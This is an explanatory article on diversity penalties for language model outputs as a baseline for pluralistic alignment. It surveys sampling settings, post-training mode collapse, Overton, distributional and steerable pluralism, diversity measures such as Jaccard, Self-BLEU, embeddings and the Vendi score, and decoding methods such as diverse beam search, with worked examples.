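# Diversity penalties on language model outputs as a baseline for pluralism, and how they fail

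## What a diversity penalty is and what pluralism asks for

A diversity penalty is a term in a scoring rule that lowers the score of a language model's answer when the answer resembles other answers. The same term with its sign reversed is a diversity reward. Developers can apply the penalty during text generation or training, usually to stop a model from repeating itself. The penalty also matters to research on pluralism, the aim of building AI systems that represent people with differing values and perspectives. Penalizing repetition is about the simplest remedy for a model that repeatedly produces the same view, so it is a natural baseline, meaning the simple method that a more elaborate one must beat under equal conditions.

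Variety and pluralism are different things, though. Ten answers can differ in wording, examples and tone and still all argue for the same side.

### How a model picks its words

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns patterns from very large amounts of text. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes the model's work as predicting which words are most likely to fit the question. At each step, the model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) it could use next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

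The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. *HPC-Coder* (2023) describes dividing every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose three words have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to about 87, 12 and 2 percent, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 51, 31 and 19 percent. The words keep the same order of probability at any temperature. A higher temperature makes each answer more random without comparing it with any other answer, so it differs from a diversity penalty, even though much of the research on variety relies on it.

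Always choosing the most likely text produces bland or looping prose, according to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), but the many very unlikely words are unreliable too. The paper proposes nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which *Decoding Decoded* (2024) defines as drawing only from the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the first two words in the example already reach 91 percent, so the third can never appear. Raising the temperature is not an easy way to add variety, since it added more incoherence than novelty in earlier work cited by Rios-Sialer (2026) in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*.

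### How training narrows the answers

A base model, which has had only its initial training on text, makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on example answers and then, usually, on human preferences. In the standard recipe, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained to score answers as those people would. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how the language model is then optimised to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty, the KL term, for drifting away from the starting model. The KL term is not a diversity penalty, because it compares the new model with the old one and does not compare answers with each other.

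The arithmetic of this recipe shows how answers concentrate. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the best solution has this form:

*new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ τ)*

Here τ is the strength of the KL term. If four answers each start at 25 percent and one earns a reward one point higher than the others, that answer rises to 48 percent when τ is 1. When τ is 0.25, it rises to 95 percent and the other three fall below 2 percent each. The same proof shows that none of them reaches zero, but a user who asks a few times will probably never see them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards one answer to the goal of maximising expected reward itself; the KL term only counteracts that pressure and needs careful tuning. If the reward tracks what most annotators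 like, the favoured answer will often be the majority's.

Researchers call this concentration on a few likely answers mode collapse, though Rios-Sialer notes that they use the term loosely. When a prompt asks for an even choice among options, instruction-tuned models return the same option in more than 94 percent of calls, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). On some of these prompts, the gap between logits exceeds 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, the odds would be about 1,100 to one.

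Training stages other than the reward step also reduce diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of models, through each stage of training and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. They measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One line of models learned first from reasoning written by two other models, and it lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity at that stage alone. A second line learned from broader sources and lost 38 percent at the same stage, then another 23 points when it was trained on preferred and rejected answers. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. This loss is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion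 in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as answers being more similar to each other than those in the target data, and reports that fine-tuning can move a model towards the target whether its answers start out too similar or too varied.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The word "diversity" does not specify a target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three, which require different behaviour from a model. Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should close its centre to private cars. Of the city's population, 70 percent would close it, 20 percent would leave it open, and 10 percent would rather charge drivers a fee.

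Overton pluralism requires the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the span of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model meets this standard if one reply sets out all three positions, or if a response set (several answers to the same prompt) covers them together. The share of residents holding each position does not matter, so a reply that discusses only closing the centre and leaving it open fails, even though 90 percent of residents hold one of those two views. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling with a minimum level of support, but a minimum of 15 percent would exclude the fee. They also warn of false balance, which a model could reduce by stating how much support each position has.

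Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the stated population does. Out of 100 independent replies, about 70 should favour closing the centre, 20 leaving it open and 10 the fee. This standard suits simulated surveys better than advice, because a user who asks once has only a one in ten chance of seeing the fee recommended. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, five replies will all omit the fee 59 percent of the time. The standard also requires someone to choose a population, and it reproduces common opinions in proportion even when they are harmful.

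Under steerable pluralism, a model should be able to answer from a perspective the user requests. If asked to answer as a supporter of the fee, it should give that person's case faithfully instead of reverting to its default answer. How many people hold the perspective doesn't matter, but users can only request a perspective they know exists. Developers must also decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels risk stereotyping the people they describe.

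No single behaviour satisfies all three. A model that always returns the same three-part reply can meet the Overton standard perfectly but fails the distributional one completely. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that alignment training makes models worse by the distributional standard. They compared models' multiple-choice answers with survey answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. After alignment training, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The one exception to this rise was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire.

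### The penalty as a baseline

In its general form a diversity penalty is one subtraction:

*score = quality − strength × similarity to other answers*

The quality term often comes from a reward model. Similarity might be the average closeness of the outputs' embeddings, though the results depend heavily on the choice of measure. The penalty's strength is a number the user sets.

Suppose a response set already contains two arguments for closing the city centre, and one of three candidates will be added next. The first is another argument for closing it, with quality 0.90 and similarity 0.95. The second argues for the fee, with quality 0.80 and similarity 0.70. The third is an off-topic history of parking meters, with quality 0.30 and similarity 0.20. At a penalty strength below 0.4, the repeated argument scores highest. Between 0.4 and 1, the argument for the fee does, and above 1, the history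 of parking meters does.

The fee wins in the middle range because it differs from the other candidates. The formula contains no list of reasonable views, no population shares and no requested perspective. A poem in favour of closing the centre could have won for the same reason. The formula would also penalise the second and third copies of a reply that fairly presents all three positions, even though the Overton standard rewards such a reply.

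The penalty is a good baseline because it uses so little information. It needs only a quality score, a similarity measure and one number, whereas more ambitious methods need survey data, a catalogue of perspectives or separately trained models. If such a method cannot beat the penalty with the same underlying model and the same number of answers, the extra information has not helped. Low cost is another reason to use the penalty as a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that interventions at the moment of use are inexpensive, immediate and open to anyone, whereas only developers can retrain a model. They tested rewording the prompt rather than a penalty, but a penalty applied during generation shares much of that advantage.

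### How alike the answers are

The best-known evidence of repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They then measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, on which identical texts score 1. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

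Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to add variety, at temperature 2, and 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. This tested randomness in word choice, not an explicit diversity penalty. They also gathered 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward models matched the average rating less well where annotators disagreed. The penalty's quality score is therefore weakest on contested questions, where pluralism matters most.

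Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues judged a similarity of 0.8 only against unrelated texts, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher than that because they share a topic and a vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs passed 0.8. Part of the effect survives, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. A comparison with people was still missing.

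*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with volunteers' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages. Similarity averaged 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The last two figures are the fairest comparison, because the first has no human equivalent: no person was asked the same prompt 50 times. The human data are limited to about three answers per prompt, and in Basque the people's answers were more alike than the models'. But the gap between a single model and people held under three embedding models and a simple count of shared character strings, and cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed it. Models' answers are more alike than people's, but by a smaller margin than the first figures suggested.

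### Narrower, or just better edited?

Similar answers might still contain everything useful. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after alignment training, using five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, overlap between a model's answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and the answers became about eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the aligned model mostly gave both sides. GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to rate a base answer as unhelpful when it contained something the aligned answer lacked. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and the merging of several views into one reply explain most of the apparent loss of diversity.

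This seriously complicates using a diversity penalty as a baseline, because the penalty would treat those balanced replies as near-duplicates and push the model away from them. However, the finding is based on small models and two English datasets, and it cannot account for views that the base model never expressed.

Later work suggests that the explanation holds for some tasks and fails for others. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. For one set of programming problems it was under 10 percent, so nearly all the lost variety had come from incorrect answers. For mathematics it was 57 to 64 percent, and for following precise instructions 83 percent. Contested questions have no answer key, so the drop cannot be split this way. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics,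 the models that had learned from two teachers lost 78 percent of their diversity. Karouzos and colleagues add that their measures cannot identify which perspectives were lost.

### Facts as well as opinions

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of the claims that models make about the world. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, broke the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their measure, Hill–Shannon diversity, gives the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual mix. On the car question, a 70-20-10 split among three views counts as about 2.2 views.

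By this measure, diversity has risen over three years in every model family tested except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Yet all 27 models scored below a plain web search. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7 percent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and giving a model retrieved web pages increased its diversity. The models date from late 2022 to 2025, so the study doesn't show whether models released in 2026 have closed the gap.

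Wright and colleagues also asked whose knowledge the claims reflected. For topics tied to eight countries, they matched the models' claims against Wikipedia in English and in the local language. English had a significant lead for five of the eight countries, and the local language led for none. The number of distinct claims can therefore rise for years while what people have written about their own country in their own language stays underrepresented.

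## Choosing what counts as a different answer

Before developers can penalise similarity, they must choose which units to compare and how to measure the distance between them. The units can be words, phrases, whole answers or the views that answers state.

Changing only the unit of comparison can change a result. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compares essays that people wrote alone with essays they wrote with help from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The assisted essays were significantly more alike on 8 of 10 topics when compared as whole texts, and on 6 when only their key points were compared.

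The choice of diversity measure also matters. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) scored six models on the variety of their vocabulary, grammar and meaning. They class vocabulary and grammar as form, and meaning as content. The scores for vocabulary and meaning had a correlation of −0.14, so varied wording did not indicate varied content. Pluralism is about content, which is much harder to measure than form.

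### Words and phrases

The Jaccard distance compares the sets of words in two answers:

*Jaccard distance = 1 − (distinct words in both answers ÷ distinct words in either answer)*

Adding "not" before "allow" in "The state should allow assisted dying" reverses the position, but the two versions share six of their seven distinct words, so their word-overlap distance is only 0.14. The paraphrase "Terminally ill patients deserve legal help to end their lives" shares no words with the original, so its distance from the original is 1.

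If the original is already in the response set and the other two sentences are candidates of equal quality, a penalty with strength 0.5 subtracts 0.43 points from the opposing view's score and nothing from the paraphrase's. The paraphrase is therefore chosen, and the set contains two statements of the same opinion. The opposing view would be chosen only if its quality score were more than 0.43 points higher than the paraphrase's.

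Two other common measures use n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, give the standard definition of n-gram diversity:

*distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams*

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that researchers designed for comparing machine translations with human ones. For answers *a* and *b*, let *pₙ* be the share of *a*'s n-grams that also occur in *b*. Then:

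*BLEU(a, b) = length factor × exp(average of ln p₁, …, ln p_N)*

*Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(a, b) over all pairs of answers*

The length factor is 1 unless *a* is shorter than *b*, in which case it lowers the score. A high Self-BLEU means that the answers repeat each other's phrases. On the assisted-dying sentences, all these measures make the same mistake:

| Measure | Original and negation | Original and paraphrase |
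|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance (higher is more different) | 0.14 | 1 |
| Distinct-1 (higher is more different) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Distinct-2 (higher is more different) | 0.64 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU with one- and two-word phrases (lower is more different) | 0.76 | 0 |

Length also distorts distinct-n, because common words recur as a text grows. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate it on samples of 40,000 n-grams for every model.

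Changing names and numbers is enough to improve these scores. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked models to write mathematics problems, and tried prompts, rather than a penalty, that requested 20 varied responses at once. Self-BLEU improved, but for the two frontier models 25 to 51 percent of the improvement disappeared when Tan and colleagues replaced names, variables and numbers with placeholders.

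### Whole answers as embeddings

Embeddings are the usual remedy for paraphrases, since they are meant to capture meaning whatever words a text uses. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of two answers, then:

*cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)*

The dot product *u · v* multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The diversity of a set of responses is often the average distance over all pairs of responses.

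The scale of cosine similarity depends on the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded comments from two political Reddit forums. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. A threshold such as the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the encoder.

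Similarity scores can also depend on the length of the text. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and found that average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words under DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, but barely changed under mpnet. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 percent of that difference between the groups remained, so most of it did not depend on what people wrote.

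A poor choice of encoder can make a diversity penalty reward short answers. A reply that sets out every side of a question tends to be long, so it could lose points for its length alone. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts within bands of similar length. They warn against relying on another common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the rest, because it can reverse a real effect.

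### From pairs to an effective number of answers

Averaging distance over pairs of answers also has a weakness, because the average rises less each time the number of views doubles. With two equally common and wholly unrelated views, two answers drawn at random have an expected distance of 0.5. With four such views it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875.

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to avoid this. They put the similarities between all *n* answers into a table, divide every entry by *n*, and calculate the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. When answers fall into groups that are identical inside and wholly unlike each other, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the set. The score is:

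*Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)*

It gives the effective number of different answers, so two, four and eight unrelated views in equal shares score 2, 4 and 8. If the similarity function treats each view as one group, ten answers to the car question that split 7-2-1 score 2.2, the same as their Hill–Shannon diversity.

The score depends entirely on the similarity function. With Jaccard similarity, the original assisted-dying sentence and its negation count as 1.3 answers, while the original and its paraphrase count as 2. The score also doesn't depend on which view is common. It stays at 2.2 if the fee gets seven answers and closing the centre gets one.

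*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures whose order, *q*, controls how much rare items count. For the 7-2-1 split, order 0 gives 3, order 1 (the original score) gives 2.2, and order 2 gives 1.9. A low order gives more weight to minority perspectives, but also to trivial variation. At order 0, every non-zero eigenvalue counts in full, so ten slightly different wordings of one view can score 10.

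Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on collections in which they controlled the number of categories (variety), how evenly items were spread across them (balance), and how far apart the categories lay (disparity). On Wikipedia sentences, average pairwise distance did poorly, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network of links between embeddings, ranked the collections best overall. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

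No measure responded to just one of the three properties. The test collections also contained 10,000 sentences on 10 to 50 topics, while a response set has perhaps ten answers to one question. A measure that can distinguish sentences about prisons from sentences about mathematics may still fail to distinguish two views about prisons.

### Negation and stance

Embeddings would fix the assisted-dying example if they placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation is. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested this with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters gave the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96. Eight of nine encoders placed the headline's negation closer to it than this paraphrase, and the ninth produced a tie. One of the eight produced similarities of 0.82 for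 the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation.

Cao then ran the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs, grouped by how similar people had judged them. For the closest paraphrases, rated 0.8 to 1, the encoders placed the paraphrase nearer than the negation in 77 percent of cases. For looser paraphrases, rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was nearer in 52 percent. Embeddings therefore improve on word overlap, but when two people argue for the same side in their own words, embeddings may do only about as well as chance at placing their arguments closer to each other than to the opposing view.

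Negation may change similarity scores even less in longer texts, because a single "not" is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants. Its similarity to the original was 0.96 after adding "very well" and 0.98 after negating it. This is only one sentence, but *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports the same pattern in a small set of medical sentences, where every model tested gave negated pairs a higher average similarity than pairs that experts considered nearly equivalent.

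Researchers have tried two ways to make sentence embeddings more sensitive to negation. Cao left the encoder unchanged and gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. This significantly improved results on negation tasks, but Cao recommends the original weights for other tasks. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes further training a sentence encoder on negated examples, after which its similarity scores correlated at 0.72 with the ratings in the paper's test set.

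Even perfect handling of "not" would not be enough to identify a text's stance, meaning the side it takes. *STANCY* (2019), a study of software that classifies stance, gives two examples. "Chess is currently not an Olympic sport, but it should be" contains a negation but supports the claim that chess belongs at the Olympics. "Many college graduates are employed in jobs that do not require college degrees" opposes the claim that college is worth it without directly denying it.

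### Entailment and stated views

Entailment-based comparison addresses the logical relation directly. A classifier reads two answers and decides whether the first entails the second (if it is true, the second must be too), contradicts it, or does neither. Guo and colleagues cite Stasaski and Hearst for a diversity measure of this kind. A simple version is:

*entailment diversity = average over all pairs of (1 for contradiction, 0 for neither, −1 for entailment)*

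If the classifier works, the assisted-dying sentence and its negation score 1, and the sentence and its paraphrase score −1, so the negation correctly counts as more different than the paraphrase.

The measure can also give misleading scores. One person may support assisted dying to relieve suffering and another because people should control their own bodies. Neither argument entails the other, so the pair scores 0 although both take the same side. Two supporters who give different dates for the same law contradict each other and score 1. The method is also slower than comparing embeddings. A set of 50 answers needs only 50 embeddings, but a classifier must process 1,225 pairs, or 2,450 if it processes each pair in both directions.

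The alternative is to label the view in each answer and compare the labels. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 sort answers to yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", and then calculated the entropy of the labels:

*entropy = −Σ (share of each label × ln of that share)*

Wording and length don't affect the entropy score unless they cause the model that assigns the labels to make a mistake. But five answers of "both" have an entropy of zero, just like five answers of "yes", so developers have to look at the labels as well as the score.

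Labelling views is difficult. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from a debate website and had GPT-4o write five longer versions of each. They then mixed sentences from different opinions and asked models to count the distinct views. The models tended to find too many, and they misread arguments that open by conceding a point to the other side. If a diversity reward used such a count, a model could score higher by restating one opinion.

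### Same meaning, different form

The embedding scores that Jiang and colleagues reported combine meaning and form in one number, so they can't show what different models' answers have in common. In a November 2026 study, Qiu, Hu, Ding and Underwood treat homogeneity as having many dimensions and find that models share meaning but differ in form.

If models already vary in form, a measure that gives credit for form will score their answers as diverse even when the views are the same. A model can then satisfy a diversity penalty based on that measure by rephrasing its answers.

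However, models can be alike in grammar even if they differ in other aspects of form. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) counted the grammatical constructions in news articles and found very little difference between models. Human writers differed more from each other than from a model.

Measuring meaning and style separately can show which kind of variety a model lacks. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The models' essays therefore varied about as much as people's in meaning but much less in style. However, the distance in meaning partly reflects the range of topics, so the models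 may still have taken the same position on each topic.

A more laborious approach is to ask specific questions about each text. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compares stories on 213 coded features, such as who narrates and whether events come in order. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were 41 percent closer on these features than stories from similar but different prompts. Some of that closeness must come from the prompts. Leaving out the features most relevant to each prompt hardly changed the figure, but this is a weak test because it removed only about two of the 213 features.

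Tan and colleagues show that a general similarity score can miss the differences people care about. They classified mathematics problems from language models and from a published curriculum by what each problem asks a student to do. When they asked Gemini 3.5 Flash directly, its problems had an average embedding similarity of 0.536, against 0.347 for the curriculum. When the prompt asked for 20 responses and their probabilities, similarity fell to 0.342, about the same as the curriculum's. Across the models, though, diversity prompts only reduced the share of problems that ask for a calculation from 81 to 64 percent, compared with 49 percent in the curriculum. Problems that ask students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed as rare as before, and most of the added variety was in the wording.

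### Matching the measure to the kind of pluralism

It makes sense to test a measure on a few pairs of answers from the intended topic before building a penalty on it. The pairs should include a view and its negation, a view and its paraphrase, two different arguments for the same side, and a short and a long version of the same answer. If the measure places a view further from its paraphrase than from its negation, the penalty will tend to remove opposing views.

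For Overton pluralism, the best unit is the stated view. A developer can split each reply into the views it contains, merge those that entail each other, and count the distinct views across the response set. To detect that a reasonable view is missing, the developer also has to match the replies to a list of reference views, because the count doesn't show which views are absent.

Measuring distributional pluralism requires knowing each view's share of the answers as well as the number of views. The usual diversity scores can rank a model higher even when its shares match the population's less closely. On the car question, a model that matched the population perfectly would score 2.2, worse than the 3 for a model that split its answers evenly among the three views. The measure should instead compare the model's shares with the population's, for example with the Jensen–Shannon distance that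 Sorensen and colleagues used.

Under steerable pluralism, how much answers should differ depends on the request. Ten answers written for a supporter of the fee should all support it, so low diversity of stance is a success there. Answers for people on opposite sides should differ in stance. Evaluators can check both conditions by labelling the stance of each answer. Distance between embeddings is a poor substitute, because a model could change its tone for each person and produce answers that lie far apart while still recommending closing the city centre every time.

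## Applying a penalty while text is generated or selected

A developer who has chosen a measure of difference can apply it without retraining the model. But the most accessible settings compare each word only with earlier words in the same answer, so they are not diversity penalties in the sense used here. Comparing one answer with another requires either the model's word probabilities or a pool of finished answers to choose from.

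### Frequency and presence penalties

Two settings reduce repetition inside a single answer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula, which changes each token's logit before the program draws the next token:

*new logit = old logit − (times used so far × frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if used at least once)*

The frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, while the presence penalty is a fixed amount applied once a token has appeared. Suppose an answer about the car question has used "close" three times, and both penalties are 0.5. The logit of "close" falls by 2, with 1.5 from the frequency penalty and 0.5 from the presence penalty. Its odds relative to any unused word drop to about 14 percent of what they were.

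OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 for reducing repetition somewhat. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably degrade the text, because the formula applies to every token, including the ones that grammar requires. After twenty uses of "the", a frequency penalty of 0.5 has lowered its logit by 10, which divides its odds by about 22,000.

OpenAI's current API reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes the presence penalty as making a model more likely to talk about new topics, but the formula uses only token counts. A model can avoid the penalty on "close" by writing "shut". A reply that covers all three positions on the car question fairly has to keep using "cars" and "centre", so it incurs larger penalties than a short one-sided reply.

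Neither setting makes one user's answer differ from another's. The counts start from zero with each new answer. If two people send the same prompt, the model begins with the same probabilities for both, and as long as the two texts match, the counts and adjustments match too. Suppose 95 percent of answers to the car question favour closing the centre, and the deciding word has not yet appeared. Its penalty is zero, so the chance that two users both receive the majority view is still 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The penalties can change which answers are common, because they alter later words, but they do so in the same way for everyone.

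### Beam search and the sibling-rank penalty

A program can compare answers during generation only if it writes several at once. Beam search, the classic method, keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each with every possible next token, and retains the extensions with the highest total log-probability. It does not sample randomly. Most of the retained answers usually share one high-probability beginning, so the final list tends to contain near-copies that differ in a word or a comma.

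Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, penalise extensions that share a parent. The program ranks the extensions of each partial answer from most to least likely and then subtracts a multiple of the rank:

*score = total log-probability − γ × rank among siblings*

Suppose a program can keep only two partial answers at a time. It currently holds "Cities should close", with a log-probability of −0.5, and "Cities should charge", with a log-probability of −1.2. The table below uses invented probabilities for the next word.

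| Extension | Log-probability | Rank among siblings | Score with γ at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close streets | −1.1 | 1 | −1.6 |
| close roads | −1.4 | 2 | −2.4 |
| charge drivers | −1.6 | 1 | −2.1 |
| charge motorists | −2.5 | 2 | −3.5 |

Ordinary beam search keeps the first two rows and permanently drops the option of charging drivers. With the penalty, and any γ above 0.2 in this example, the program keeps "close streets" and "charge drivers". But the formula doesn't compare words or meanings. If the second partial answer had been "Cities should shut", with the same probabilities, the penalty would have kept a synonym in the same way.

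Li and colleagues tested the penalty on dialogue from film subtitles, news summaries and English-to-German translation. It helped most when a second scoring step, called reranking, picked the final answer from the list of candidates. For long film replies, the penalty raised the BLEU score against the real next line from 0.89 to 1.06 without reranking and from 1.17 to 1.68 with it. Translation scores did not improve without reranking, but rose from 21.5 to 22.1 with it. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence has few good translations, so ordinary beam search already finds a strong one.

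All these scores measure closeness to a human reference text, so they show that a varied list can contain a better answer, but not that it contains more viewpoints. They also depend on the reranker, since one that favours majority views would discard other views from the list.

A fixed γ suits some prompts better than others, so Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose γ for each input. When human judges compared dialogue replies from this version with those from ordinary beam search, they preferred this version's reply in 62 percent of comparisons and beam search's in 16 percent, with ties in the rest.

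### Diverse Beam Search

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, compare the texts themselves. Their algorithm splits the partial answers into groups and handles the groups in order at each step. The first group runs ordinary beam search. Every later group has to take account of the groups before it:

*score = log-probability + λ × (sum of dissimilarities to the earlier groups' partial answers)*

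The strength is λ. In the simplest version, which they call Hamming diversity, the dissimilarity is −1 for each earlier candidate that has the same token at the same position and 0 otherwise. The formula then becomes:

*score = log-probability − λ × (times earlier groups chose this token at this position)*

Suppose three groups, each with one candidate, are answering a contested question and have all written "The state should". The model gives "allow" a probability of 0.70 as the next word, "permit" 0.20 and "ban" 0.08. The natural logarithms of these are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.53. The first group has no penalty, so it takes "allow".

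| Next word | Group 1 | Group 2, λ = 2 | Group 3, λ = 2 | Group 3, λ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow | **−0.36** | −2.36 | **−2.36** | −2.56 |
| permit | −1.61 | **−1.61** | −3.61 | −3.81 |
| ban | −2.53 | −2.53 | −2.53 | **−2.53** |

At strength 2, the second group selects "permit", which means the same as "allow". For the third group, "allow" and "permit" each carry one penalty and "ban" carries none, but "allow" is so much more probable that it still scores higher than "ban", −2.36 to −2.53. The three answers therefore use two different words but all express the same position. The third group selects "ban" only when λ exceeds the logarithm of 0.70 ÷ 0.08, about 2.17.

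That is far above the usual settings. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks and datasets, and that very high values produced ungrammatical text. In the example, all three groups choose "allow" at 0.5. At 0.8, the third group moves to "permit" because "allow" has been penalised twice by then, but no group would reach "ban" until the sixth. In a real answer, the groups could still diverge at later words. But the example shows that the penalty moves groups down the model's list of likely words, where synonyms of the most likely word can come before its opposite.

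The Hamming version also misses a repeated phrase that has shifted by one word, because its tokens are then in different positions. Vijayakumar and colleagues tried three alternatives. One weakens the penalty once two texts have diverged enough, another penalises shared n-grams wherever they occur, and the third uses word embeddings to penalise similar words, so that "permit" receives part of the penalty on "allow".

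The embedding version can avoid the synonym problem in some cases. Suppose the similarity to "allow" is 0.8 for "permit" and 0.3 for "ban". The second group then goes straight to "ban" without choosing "permit" first, but only once λ passes 3.1, because "ban" is now also penalized. This advantage disappears if the embeddings put "ban" as close to "allow" as "permit" is, and Cao's results on negated sentences give reason not to assume that opposites lie far apart. In the original tests on image captions, the Hamming version did best of the four.

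Those tests used small recurrent networks, the standard language models of the time. On PASCAL-50S, a set of images with many human captions each, the measure of distinct four-word phrases rose from 2.50 with ordinary beam search to 7.33 with Diverse Beam Search. The best caption in each list of 20 also matched the human captions slightly better. People who had to choose between the two methods preferred Diverse Beam Search 60 percent of the time. A penalty can only help where there are several good things to say, and the preference rose from about 50 percent for simple images to 84 percent for complex ones, although only 110 images were classed as complex.

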